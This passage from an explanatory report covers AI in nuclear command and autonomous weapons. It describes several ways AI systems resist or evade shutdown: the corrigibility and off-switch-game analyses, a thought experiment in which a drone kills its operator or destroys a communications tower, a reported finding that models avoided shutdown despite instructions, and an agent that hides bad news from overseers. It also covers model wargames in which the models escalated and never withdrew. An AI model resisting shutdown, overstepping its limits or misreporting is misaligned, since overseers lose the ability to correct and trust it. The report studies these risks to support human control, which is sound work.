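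Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, featured in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing badly. Deadlines changed their behaviour. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive near the end of games with a known deadline.

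A sample of 21 games is small, and the 95 per cent figure applies to this game, not to the odds of a real war. The scenarios began in a serious crisis, gave the models a ladder of escalation options, and counted lost territory as defeat. The game also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show that the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on how the researchers set up the simulated discussion.

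Payne's most useful result for nuclear command is probably the models' refusal to withdraw. A staff officer who asked such a model for options might get five forms of pressure and no way to back down, and the president might never learn that the list was incomplete. The models' sensitivity to deadlines is also troubling, because a missile warning imposes a deadline. A command considering a language model could test for both effects using its own model and instructions, preferably with human staff facing the same scenarios.

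### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised human control over nuclear weapons in single sentences, which cover different parts of the chain.

| Date | Who | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Statement of national policies |
| October 2022 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy that a later president can replace |
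| November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements after a meeting |
| December 2024 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decisions | Domestic law that states a policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Command, control and communications systems as a whole | Non-binding resolution |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and the United States | Nothing specified | Declaration that does not mention AI |

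The word "informing" in the 2022 statements extends human involvement back from the launch order to the warnings and assessments behind it. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the American sentence appeared in a passage on unintended escalation. McGuire said it got through almost because defence officials had bigger concerns. No published text explains which actions count as "critical", so the promise could cover every automated missile classification or only the final briefing.

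China took longer to commit. In September 2024 about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI endorsed a pledge of human control over nuclear use, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The organisers had not invited Russia. On 16 November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, GZERO Media (2024) reported. Vaddi called this a much simpler and less expansive statement than the American one, and he wouldn't call it an agreement. It omits the American statement's reference to "informing" decisions, so a country could let software do all the warning and assessment and still keep the promise.

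The US statute is part of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024. It states a policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from commanders, or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, but it sets no test or penalty. A forged order or an automatic launch would clearly violate the policy, but a misleading warning display might not, because the statute mainly covers what happens after the president decides.

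General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight over all of NC3, including the parts that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states that have not done so to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Mexico proposed the text, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

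The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

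RSIS summarises their reasons. Russia considered the debate premature before the nuclear-armed states had discussed the matter among themselves. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks outside NC3 and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and disclose information about them. The United States objected more harshly to a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying that the UN was starting towards a "global governance regime" for AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

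The three Western states have a point about the text, which mentions AI's possible benefits for verifying disarmament but not for early warning. Still, the resolution doesn't prohibit AI in NC3, and its demand is close to what these three governments had already promised. They may have been more reluctant to accept the broader wording, "control and oversight" of entire systems, or the request to publish how they implement their policies.

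Later meetings added little. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference also failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting the size of the American and Russian arsenals had expired earlier that year.

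On 19 November 2026 Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. Xinhua's full text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three countries promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. The declaration does not mention AI or human control. The dialogue could cover both, and a shared commitment on them would be the first of these arrangements to include Russia. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. As a first step, the three governments could tell one another what they mean by "informing" a decision and whether any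 warning reaches their leaders without passing through a learned model.

Two weeks later, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risks and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WPXI. The treaty has 75 parties, and another 46 countries attended as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

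## Whether a learning system accepts being stopped

Unlike a reactor with an automatic trip or a simple munition with a timer, software that plans ahead may be able to predict that someone will halt it and act to make that less likely. Whether a stop condition works then depends partly on how the software scores its own shutdown.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid a halt

Suppose a delivery robot predicts the likely results of each available action and picks the one most likely to get a parcel to its address. If a guard at the gate often switches robots off, a route that avoids the guard scores higher, because a robot that is switched off can't deliver the parcel. This happens even though nobody has programmed the robot to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point when he said that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, as quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*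 (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

A more formal version of the argument involves counting the goals for which shutdown is the best choice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a small virtual world in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or a permanent shutdown state. The agent keeps some choice of where to go next only if it enters a room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rooms contain nine places to end up, and that the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of them or in the shutdown state. Shutdown is then the best choice for only one goal in ten.

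However, engineers don't pick goals at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also points out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may give it reason not to avoid being stopped. Designers therefore can't use the counting argument to predict what a particular system will do, but it does give them a reason to check whether any of the system's goals favour accepting a halt.

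### Corrigibility and the trouble with rewards

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve its creators' ability to stop it as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

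An obvious way to make a learning system accept being stopped is to reward it for shutting down on request, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's normal work is worth 10 points and that its operator has a 50 per cent chance of pressing the stop button. The system can interfere to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but interfering takes effort, which reduces the value of the work to 9 points. The system picks the option with the highest expected score.

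| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 points | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 points | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 4 for being stopped, the system tries to keep the operator away from the stop button, but with a reward of 20 it tries to get the operator to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that a system with the higher reward might deliberately do harm to get itself stopped. The system leaves the button alone only when the reward roughly equals the value of the work. That value changes as the work goes on, so a reward that was right at first may later be too low.

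The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed continually adjusting a system's reward so that it always gets exactly as much from shutting down as it would expect to get if nobody pressed the shutdown button. *Corrigibility* identifies two faults in a version of this idea. One is that the system won't give up even a tiny amount of reward to make the machines it builds obey a shutdown command, because the adjustment compensates it for any loss.

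The second fault is that the system has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown whenever its luck is bad. Suppose the work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it is worth 5 on average. The system could build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected earnings "if nobody pressed the button" rise to 10, and the reward for shutting down rises with them.

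Penalties for resisting a halt have a different weakness. Soares and colleagues objected that penalising one way of avoiding correction leaves the system with a reason to search for others. Years later, in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a case that illustrates this, though he afterwards said that it was a thought experiment and that the air force had never run such a simulation. In his account, a simulated drone killed its operator for withholding permission to attack. After training had penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

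### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach. They asked what would happen if a machine aimed to benefit a person but was unsure what would benefit them. Their game has one machine, one human and one proposed action. The machine moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human. The human then gets whatever the action is worth, good or bad.
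2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. The human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine estimates a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than the 0 from switching off. If the machine defers to a human who judges perfectly, the human allows the action only when it is good. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, so the machine does best by leaving the off switch enabled.

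Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the machine information it lacks. A machine that treated the off switch as a random event would learn nothing from it and would have no such reason to defer.

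Real operators make mistakes. Suppose the human errs at a rate *e* in both directions, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones equally often:

value of deferring = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, as long as *e* is below about 46 per cent, so it is worth consulting even an operator who does only slightly better than a coin toss.

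Now suppose the machine is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only if *e* is below about 2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement.

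### Confident machines and tired operators

A soldier at the end of a night shift is a better judge than a toddler, but may well be wrong more than 2 per cent of the time. If the operator's error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent overnight, a machine that is 99 per cent sure has reason to defer to the operator in the evening but to bypass them before dawn.

If the machine's confidence is justified, bypassing the operator gives better results on average. The danger is misplaced confidence. If the machine is 99 per cent sure but such actions are good only 70 per cent of the time, and the operator errs 5 per cent of the time, acting at once is worth 1 and deferring is worth 6.35, yet the machine would calculate that acting is worth more. Designers could make the machine less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially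 when it has many actions to choose from.

The machine's incentive to defer also depends on which kind of error the operator makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error. In the example, the confident machine loses nothing by deferring to an operator who approves everything, because the result is the same as acting. An operator who catches every bad action but also stops 3 good ones in 100 lowers the value of deferring to about 9.6, below the 9.7 for acting. The machine therefore has a reason to bypass the more careful operator. A long record of deferring to people who never refuse is weak evidence that a system will accept a refusal.

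The machine's willingness to defer may also wear off, because a machine that defers out of uncertainty has less reason to do so as it learns. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it for general readers. In the example, observing more human decisions might raise the machine's confidence from 70 to 99 per cent, which would cut the human error rate it tolerates from 46 per cent to 2. If it became certain, any human error would make deferring the worse choice, a result that *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also derives.

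Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that the machine may misread the human. If the operator errs 1 per cent of the time and a noisy link garbles 2 per cent of answers, the combined error rate is about 3 per cent, which is too high for the confident machine to defer to the operator. The machine might also follow a decision rule that doesn't always value information. Some cautious rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, including being misled by new evidence, so a designer who wants a cautious machine could end up with one that prefers not to ask the operator.

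Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a machine whose model of human values is wrong. Such a machine may ignore a shutdown command because it misinterprets what the command reveals about those values. Carey concludes that a machine's uncertainty about human values is no substitute for a working shutdown button. This seems right, since people need the button most when the machine's reasoning has gone wrong, and the off-switch game relies on that reasoning.

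### Learning from interruptions

A system that doesn't plan for being stopped may still learn to avoid it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes carried in.

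"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a system does so depends on its learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action's value using the best action available next, even if the operator forced a different one. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small change corrects this.

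The proof assumes that the operator has given the robot a correct reward for the task, and that interruptions are not so frequent early on that they prevent the robot from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly. Developers mostly use these methods to train language models with reinforcement learning, so the result for Q-learning may not apply to those models.

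### Preferences that ignore how long a run lasts

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. On Thorstad's account of the main theorem, an agent will choose to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. Thornley proposes removing that preference by making the agent's preferences incomplete.

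An agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long one will choose the long one if it comes with a small bonus. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between the two even with the bonus. Thornley's agents would have preferences only between runs of the same length. They would try to do well whether they had an hour or a day, but would make no effort to turn the hour into a day.

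Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in this way in 2026. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The training reward encouraged them to vary the length of their games. They learned to choose lengths almost at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad objects that the training makes an agent pass up better outcomes. In his example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect the better prize. The trained agent presses the button about half the time, however large the prize is. That would be a serious defect in an agent that could legitimately ask for another hour to finish repairing a database. It matters much less if only the operators can extend a run, as with a munition on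 a one-hour timer, but in that case the timer already enforces the limit.

### Whether present models have goals

All these arguments assume that the machine pursues goals fairly consistently. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. A model can also behave quite differently after a small change in its instructions, which casts doubt on whether it has one stable goal to protect.

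But a system may resist being stopped even if its goal lasts only as long as the task, and that goal may come from the user's own instructions. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2026 that some leading models sometimes avoided a shutdown even when instructed to allow it.

Thorstad thinks agents may respond quite differently once someone asks them to stop. His dog prefers to keep a disgusting object in its mouth but drops it when told to. A request to stop also warns the agent that carrying on may do harm. He is arguing against the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. This is less reassuring for weapons, because a system that ignored one halt command in a hundred could still destroy a hospital, even if it were no threat to humanity.

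### Which systems the argument touches

A system has a reason to avoid being stopped only if it can predict the stop, affect whether it happens, and choose actions by their expected results. A munition with a fixed search pattern and a stored boundary does none of these things, even if it uses a learned model to recognise radars. MCAS on the 737 MAX repeatedly counteracted its pilots' inputs, but only because it followed a fixed rule.

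A drone that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator is a less clear case. Suppose the simulated operators abort some attacks and each abort scores zero. Flights behind hills, where the radio link is poor, would then score better because fewer abort commands get through, and training could favour such routes even if the drone has no representation of an operator. Developers could leave aborted runs out of the score, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs can introduce its own bias. Developers could also check whether the trained drone loses its link more often than the terrain explains.

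The argument applies most directly to an AI agent that plans over several hours. Such an agent may read a message saying that someone will stop it at five o'clock, and it may have the passwords to change the schedule. A run-time monitor that the agent can't alter removes many ways to avoid being stopped, whatever the agent's goals are. The agent can still influence the people who control the monitor, for example by leaving bad news out of a progress report.

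Designers must also decide whose halt commands the system should obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. It describes building a corrigible agent with safeguards against misuse as an unsolved problem. Designers of an office agent can make the problem easier by letting almost any employee halt it but only a few restart it, since a mistaken halt usually does little harm. A weapon's designers have less freedom, because an enemy who could send a halt command could easily stop every attack.

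## What testing can show about a limit

Even a munition that cannot resist a halt can break a limit if its timer, navigation or software is faulty. Manufacturers and armed forces look for such faults in several ways. In verification, engineers check that the product matches its written specification, for instance that a timer disarms the warhead after 60 minutes. In validation, they check that the specification suits its purpose. A timer that counts correctly from launch would pass verification but fail validation if commanders need the 60 minutes to start when the munition reaches its search area. In operational testing, troops use the finished system in conditions like those of combat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes this in *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) as evaluating how a new vessel performs in "realistic and relevant conditions".

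If every test is clean, the manufacturer can truthfully report that nobody saw a breach. But a commander needs to know how often breaches will happen in future, and clean tests are only limited evidence of that.

### The rule of three

Suppose a munition leaves its permitted area on a fixed share *p* of flights, and one flight has no effect on the next. The chance that a flight is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* flights in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for a program that fails on some of its inputs. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

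(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The resulting 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 later uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
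| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Showing that breaches are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. After 3,000 clean trials, the munition may be perfect, but there could also be around ten breaches in the next 10,000 uses. The 95 per cent means that a munition with a failure rate above the bound would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the tests. This is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how likely the various rates were before testing, just as the chance that a missile alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand.

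If the munition strays once in 3,000 flights, the bound rises to about 1 in 630. Engineers will normally repair the fault, but the repaired version has not flown at all. If the manufacturer drops the bad flight from the record and counts the other 2,999 as clean, it is assuming that the repair worked and caused no new fault.

The time and money needed for 30,000 trials vary greatly with the limit being tested. A hundred timers on a bench could complete that many one-hour trials in under two weeks. If each trial instead destroyed a munition with a hypothetical price of $100,000, the munitions alone would cost $3 billion.

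### Rates beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli of NASA looked at much stricter requirements. Engineers have traditionally wanted life-critical systems to fail no more than once in 10 million to once in a billion missions of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take about 114 years.

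Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from almost every input to fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Separate teams can also write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. More testing can't show that versions fail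 independently, because joint failures that happened once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that people often require the most critical software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. The international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

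A well-funded programme could test some of a loitering munition's limits to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the munition may not need a rate as low as 1 in a billion. Software that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would need a failure rate far lower than any test programme could show.

### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three applies to future uses only if they resemble the trials. Machine-learning researchers call a difference between the two distribution shift.

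New terrain is the easiest difference to deal with, because testers can usually go there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition completes 3,000 test flights without a breach, 100 of them over towns, where tall buildings reflect satellite signals. The upper bound on the breach rate is 1 in 1,000 for all flights together, but 3 in 100 for flights over towns. If an army then makes half of its next 10,000 flights over towns, it could have about 150 breaches there, although the combined bound suggested no more than ten across all 10,000 flights. Another 3,000 test flights over desert would not improve the estimate for towns, so the extra tests would have to take place over towns.

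More trials of the same kind help least against an enemy who adapts. A failure rate describes conditions that occur by chance, but an enemy can search for a condition that makes the munition fail and then create it deliberately. If a particular false satellite signal would occur by accident on one flight in a million, 30,000 tests would probably miss it, yet an enemy who discovered it could transmit it every day. A red team, testers who play the enemy, can look for such weaknesses so that engineers can repair them. If the team finds none, how much that result shows depends on the team's skill and equipment, and nobody can convert the result into a failure rate.

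Software updates raise the same problem as the repaired munition, but much more often. If a manufacturer updates the munition every week and can fly 300 trials of each version, testing alone never brings the bound for any version below 1 in 100. Automated tests can at least replay thousands of recorded situations on each new version and catch old mistakes that have returned. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a Pentagon instruction of September 2026 connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and release software. Keeping the time and area limits in a separate monitor also preserves most of the evidence about those limits after an update.

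Systems may also interfere with one another. Ten munitions form 45 pairs, and any pair might jam each other's radios or swerve to avoid the same collision. Testing them in groups helps, but a flight of ten is only one trial of the group. It also isn't ten independent trials of a munition, since all ten share the same weather, map and software. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that limiting the interactions, for instance by giving each munition its own height and sector, is often better than testing them all.

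### Proof, simulation and records from use

A formal proof can establish that a small program follows its specification for every possible input. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Testing could not have covered every case. But the proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler that translates C into machine instructions, and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct.

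Engineers could prove that the munition's run-time monitor never passes an arming order while the reported position is outside the area. This would not prove that the reported position is correct or that the warhead cannot arm by some other route. They also could not prove that the munition attacks only military radars, because that rule has no complete mathematical definition.

Simulation makes it cheap to run many trials. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies call for repeated rounds of testing, including with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular physical system. A million clean runs would put the bound at 3 in a million, but only for the simulated munition. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator omits some effect of jamming, and that this effect would make the real munition stray once in 100 flights.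 That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected rate, more than 30 times the bound from the simulation, and more simulated runs would not reduce it. Engineers can reduce it by using the simulator to predict the results of real flights, especially flights near the boundary and under jamming, and then checking the predictions.

Records from actual use avoid the artificial conditions of testing, but they are available only after any harm has happened. They may also be incomplete, because a loitering munition destroys itself and there may be no witness who knows where the boundary was. If observers would notice only one breach in four, 3,000 uses without a reported breach give an upper bound on the breach rate of 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 1,000. A munition that transmits its position until impact would make the record much more useful, at least where the enemy isn't jamming it.

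### A safety case for the area limit

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety. British regulators require one for offshore oil platforms. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that the claim must be explicit, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of an American intelligence agency, similarly calls for the military to accredit AI models for specific uses instead of giving them general approval.

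The claim "This munition will not attack outside its area" is therefore too broad. A claim that people could examine might be that one named software version, launched by trained crews over land, will strike outside its area at most once in 10,000 launches. That allows ten failures per 100,000 launches, which the manufacturer can divide among the steps of the argument. All these figures are invented.

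| Step | Failures allowed per 100,000 launches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The crew enters the area that the commander intended | 2 | 150,000 clean entries on training consoles |
| The munition's true position stays within the error it allows for (weakest step) | 5 | 300 clean flights against jamming and false signals |
| The monitor blocks arming if the munition might be too near the edge | 1 | A formal proof, and a review of the compiler and processor |
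| The warhead cannot explode without the monitor's signal | 1 | 300,000 clean bench trials of the circuit |
| A munition that arms inside the area does not strike outside it | 1 | A calculation from its speed and turning circle, checked in test dives |

The manufacturer can add up the allowances even if some failures share a cause, because the chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of each step's chance of failing. The entries and the bench trials are just enough to support their allowances. The proof and the calculation depend on the reviewers' judgement.

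The second step is the weakest. Its 300 clean flights support a failure rate of 1 in 100, or 1,000 failures per 100,000 launches, which is 200 times the allowance. Showing by testing that the step meets the allowance would take 60,000 clean flights, and the enemy might still use a signal that the testers had not tried.

Changing the design would help more. If the munition ignored satellite signals after launch and relied on inertial navigation, an enemy could not mislead it by radio in flight, and engineers could measure on the ground how quickly its position errors grow. But it would have to end its mission sooner, and the argument would depend heavily on a correct position at launch.

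Reviewers may also be wrong about the argument as a whole. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and expect expert judgement to remain important. Suppose reviewers are 99 per cent confident that breaches occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 launches, but don't know what the rate would be if they are wrong. In the worst case, a breach is certain if they are wrong, so the chance of a breach on the next launch is about 1 per cent, almost all of it due to the reviewers' doubt.

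A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case was full of errors, and that many people had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone other than the manufacturer therefore needs to examine the case and be free to reject it.

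### What American weapons testing requires

In the United States, much of that work falls to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983. By law, a major weapon programme generally can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, and the director must report whether the testing was adequate.

The Department of Defense directive quoted earlier, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also required testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous weapons would work against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures. The weapons had to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials had to approve most new designs before formal development and again before fielding. They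 had to review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures changed enough to take it outside the earlier approval. The directive exempted some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

Scharre (2023) noted that the previous version had required these measures to "ensure" the result, and called the new wording, "provide sufficient confidence," a softer requirement. The new wording is more accurate, since testing can't ensure such things, but it doesn't specify a failure rate. The directive left it to an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that President Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, so these requirements may have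 changed.

The office that checks the testing has shrunk. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop functions that the law did not require. He called these functions redundant and said the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Senator Warren's office (2026), in a critical letter that cites GAO's audit, says authorised civilian posts were cut from 126 to 30. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the posts listed by unit add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The cyber programme went from 10 posts to 5 and back up to 9, while the unit for land weapons fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

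The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes or subjects outside their expertise, which increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. As Military Times points out, GAO identified a risk but did not confirm a case in which a weapon had reached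 troops with an undetected problem.

Outsiders can now also examine less of the office's evidence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reported that on 30 July 2026 the office's director restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses. Warren and other critics replied that the law requires an unclassified version without such restrictions. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies of the old reports online.

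The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for an autonomous weapon, since a report identifying the false signals that defeat its area limit would help an enemy use them. That justifies removing those details, or showing them only to cleared examiners outside the chain of command, but it doesn't justify hiding how many trials the weapon completed and how many it failed. Without those two numbers, an outsider can't calculate even the simple bound of 3/*n*.

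### The comparison with human crews

Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that nobody has proved human-operated weapons safe to this standard either. No air force is known to have shown, in 30,000 trials without a violation, that its crews stay within their limits, and the gunship crew at Kunduz attacked a hospital. On this view, if a munition makes half as many mistakes as a crew, rejecting it for lack of proof would lead to more deaths.

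Comparing error rates is a sensible test when commanders would otherwise carry out the same attack with a crew. It can also take fewer trials than proving a very low rate. If crews err in 1 attack in 100 and the munition in 1 in 200, about 4,700 trials of each would give testers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But if the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, testers would need about 470,000 trials of each.

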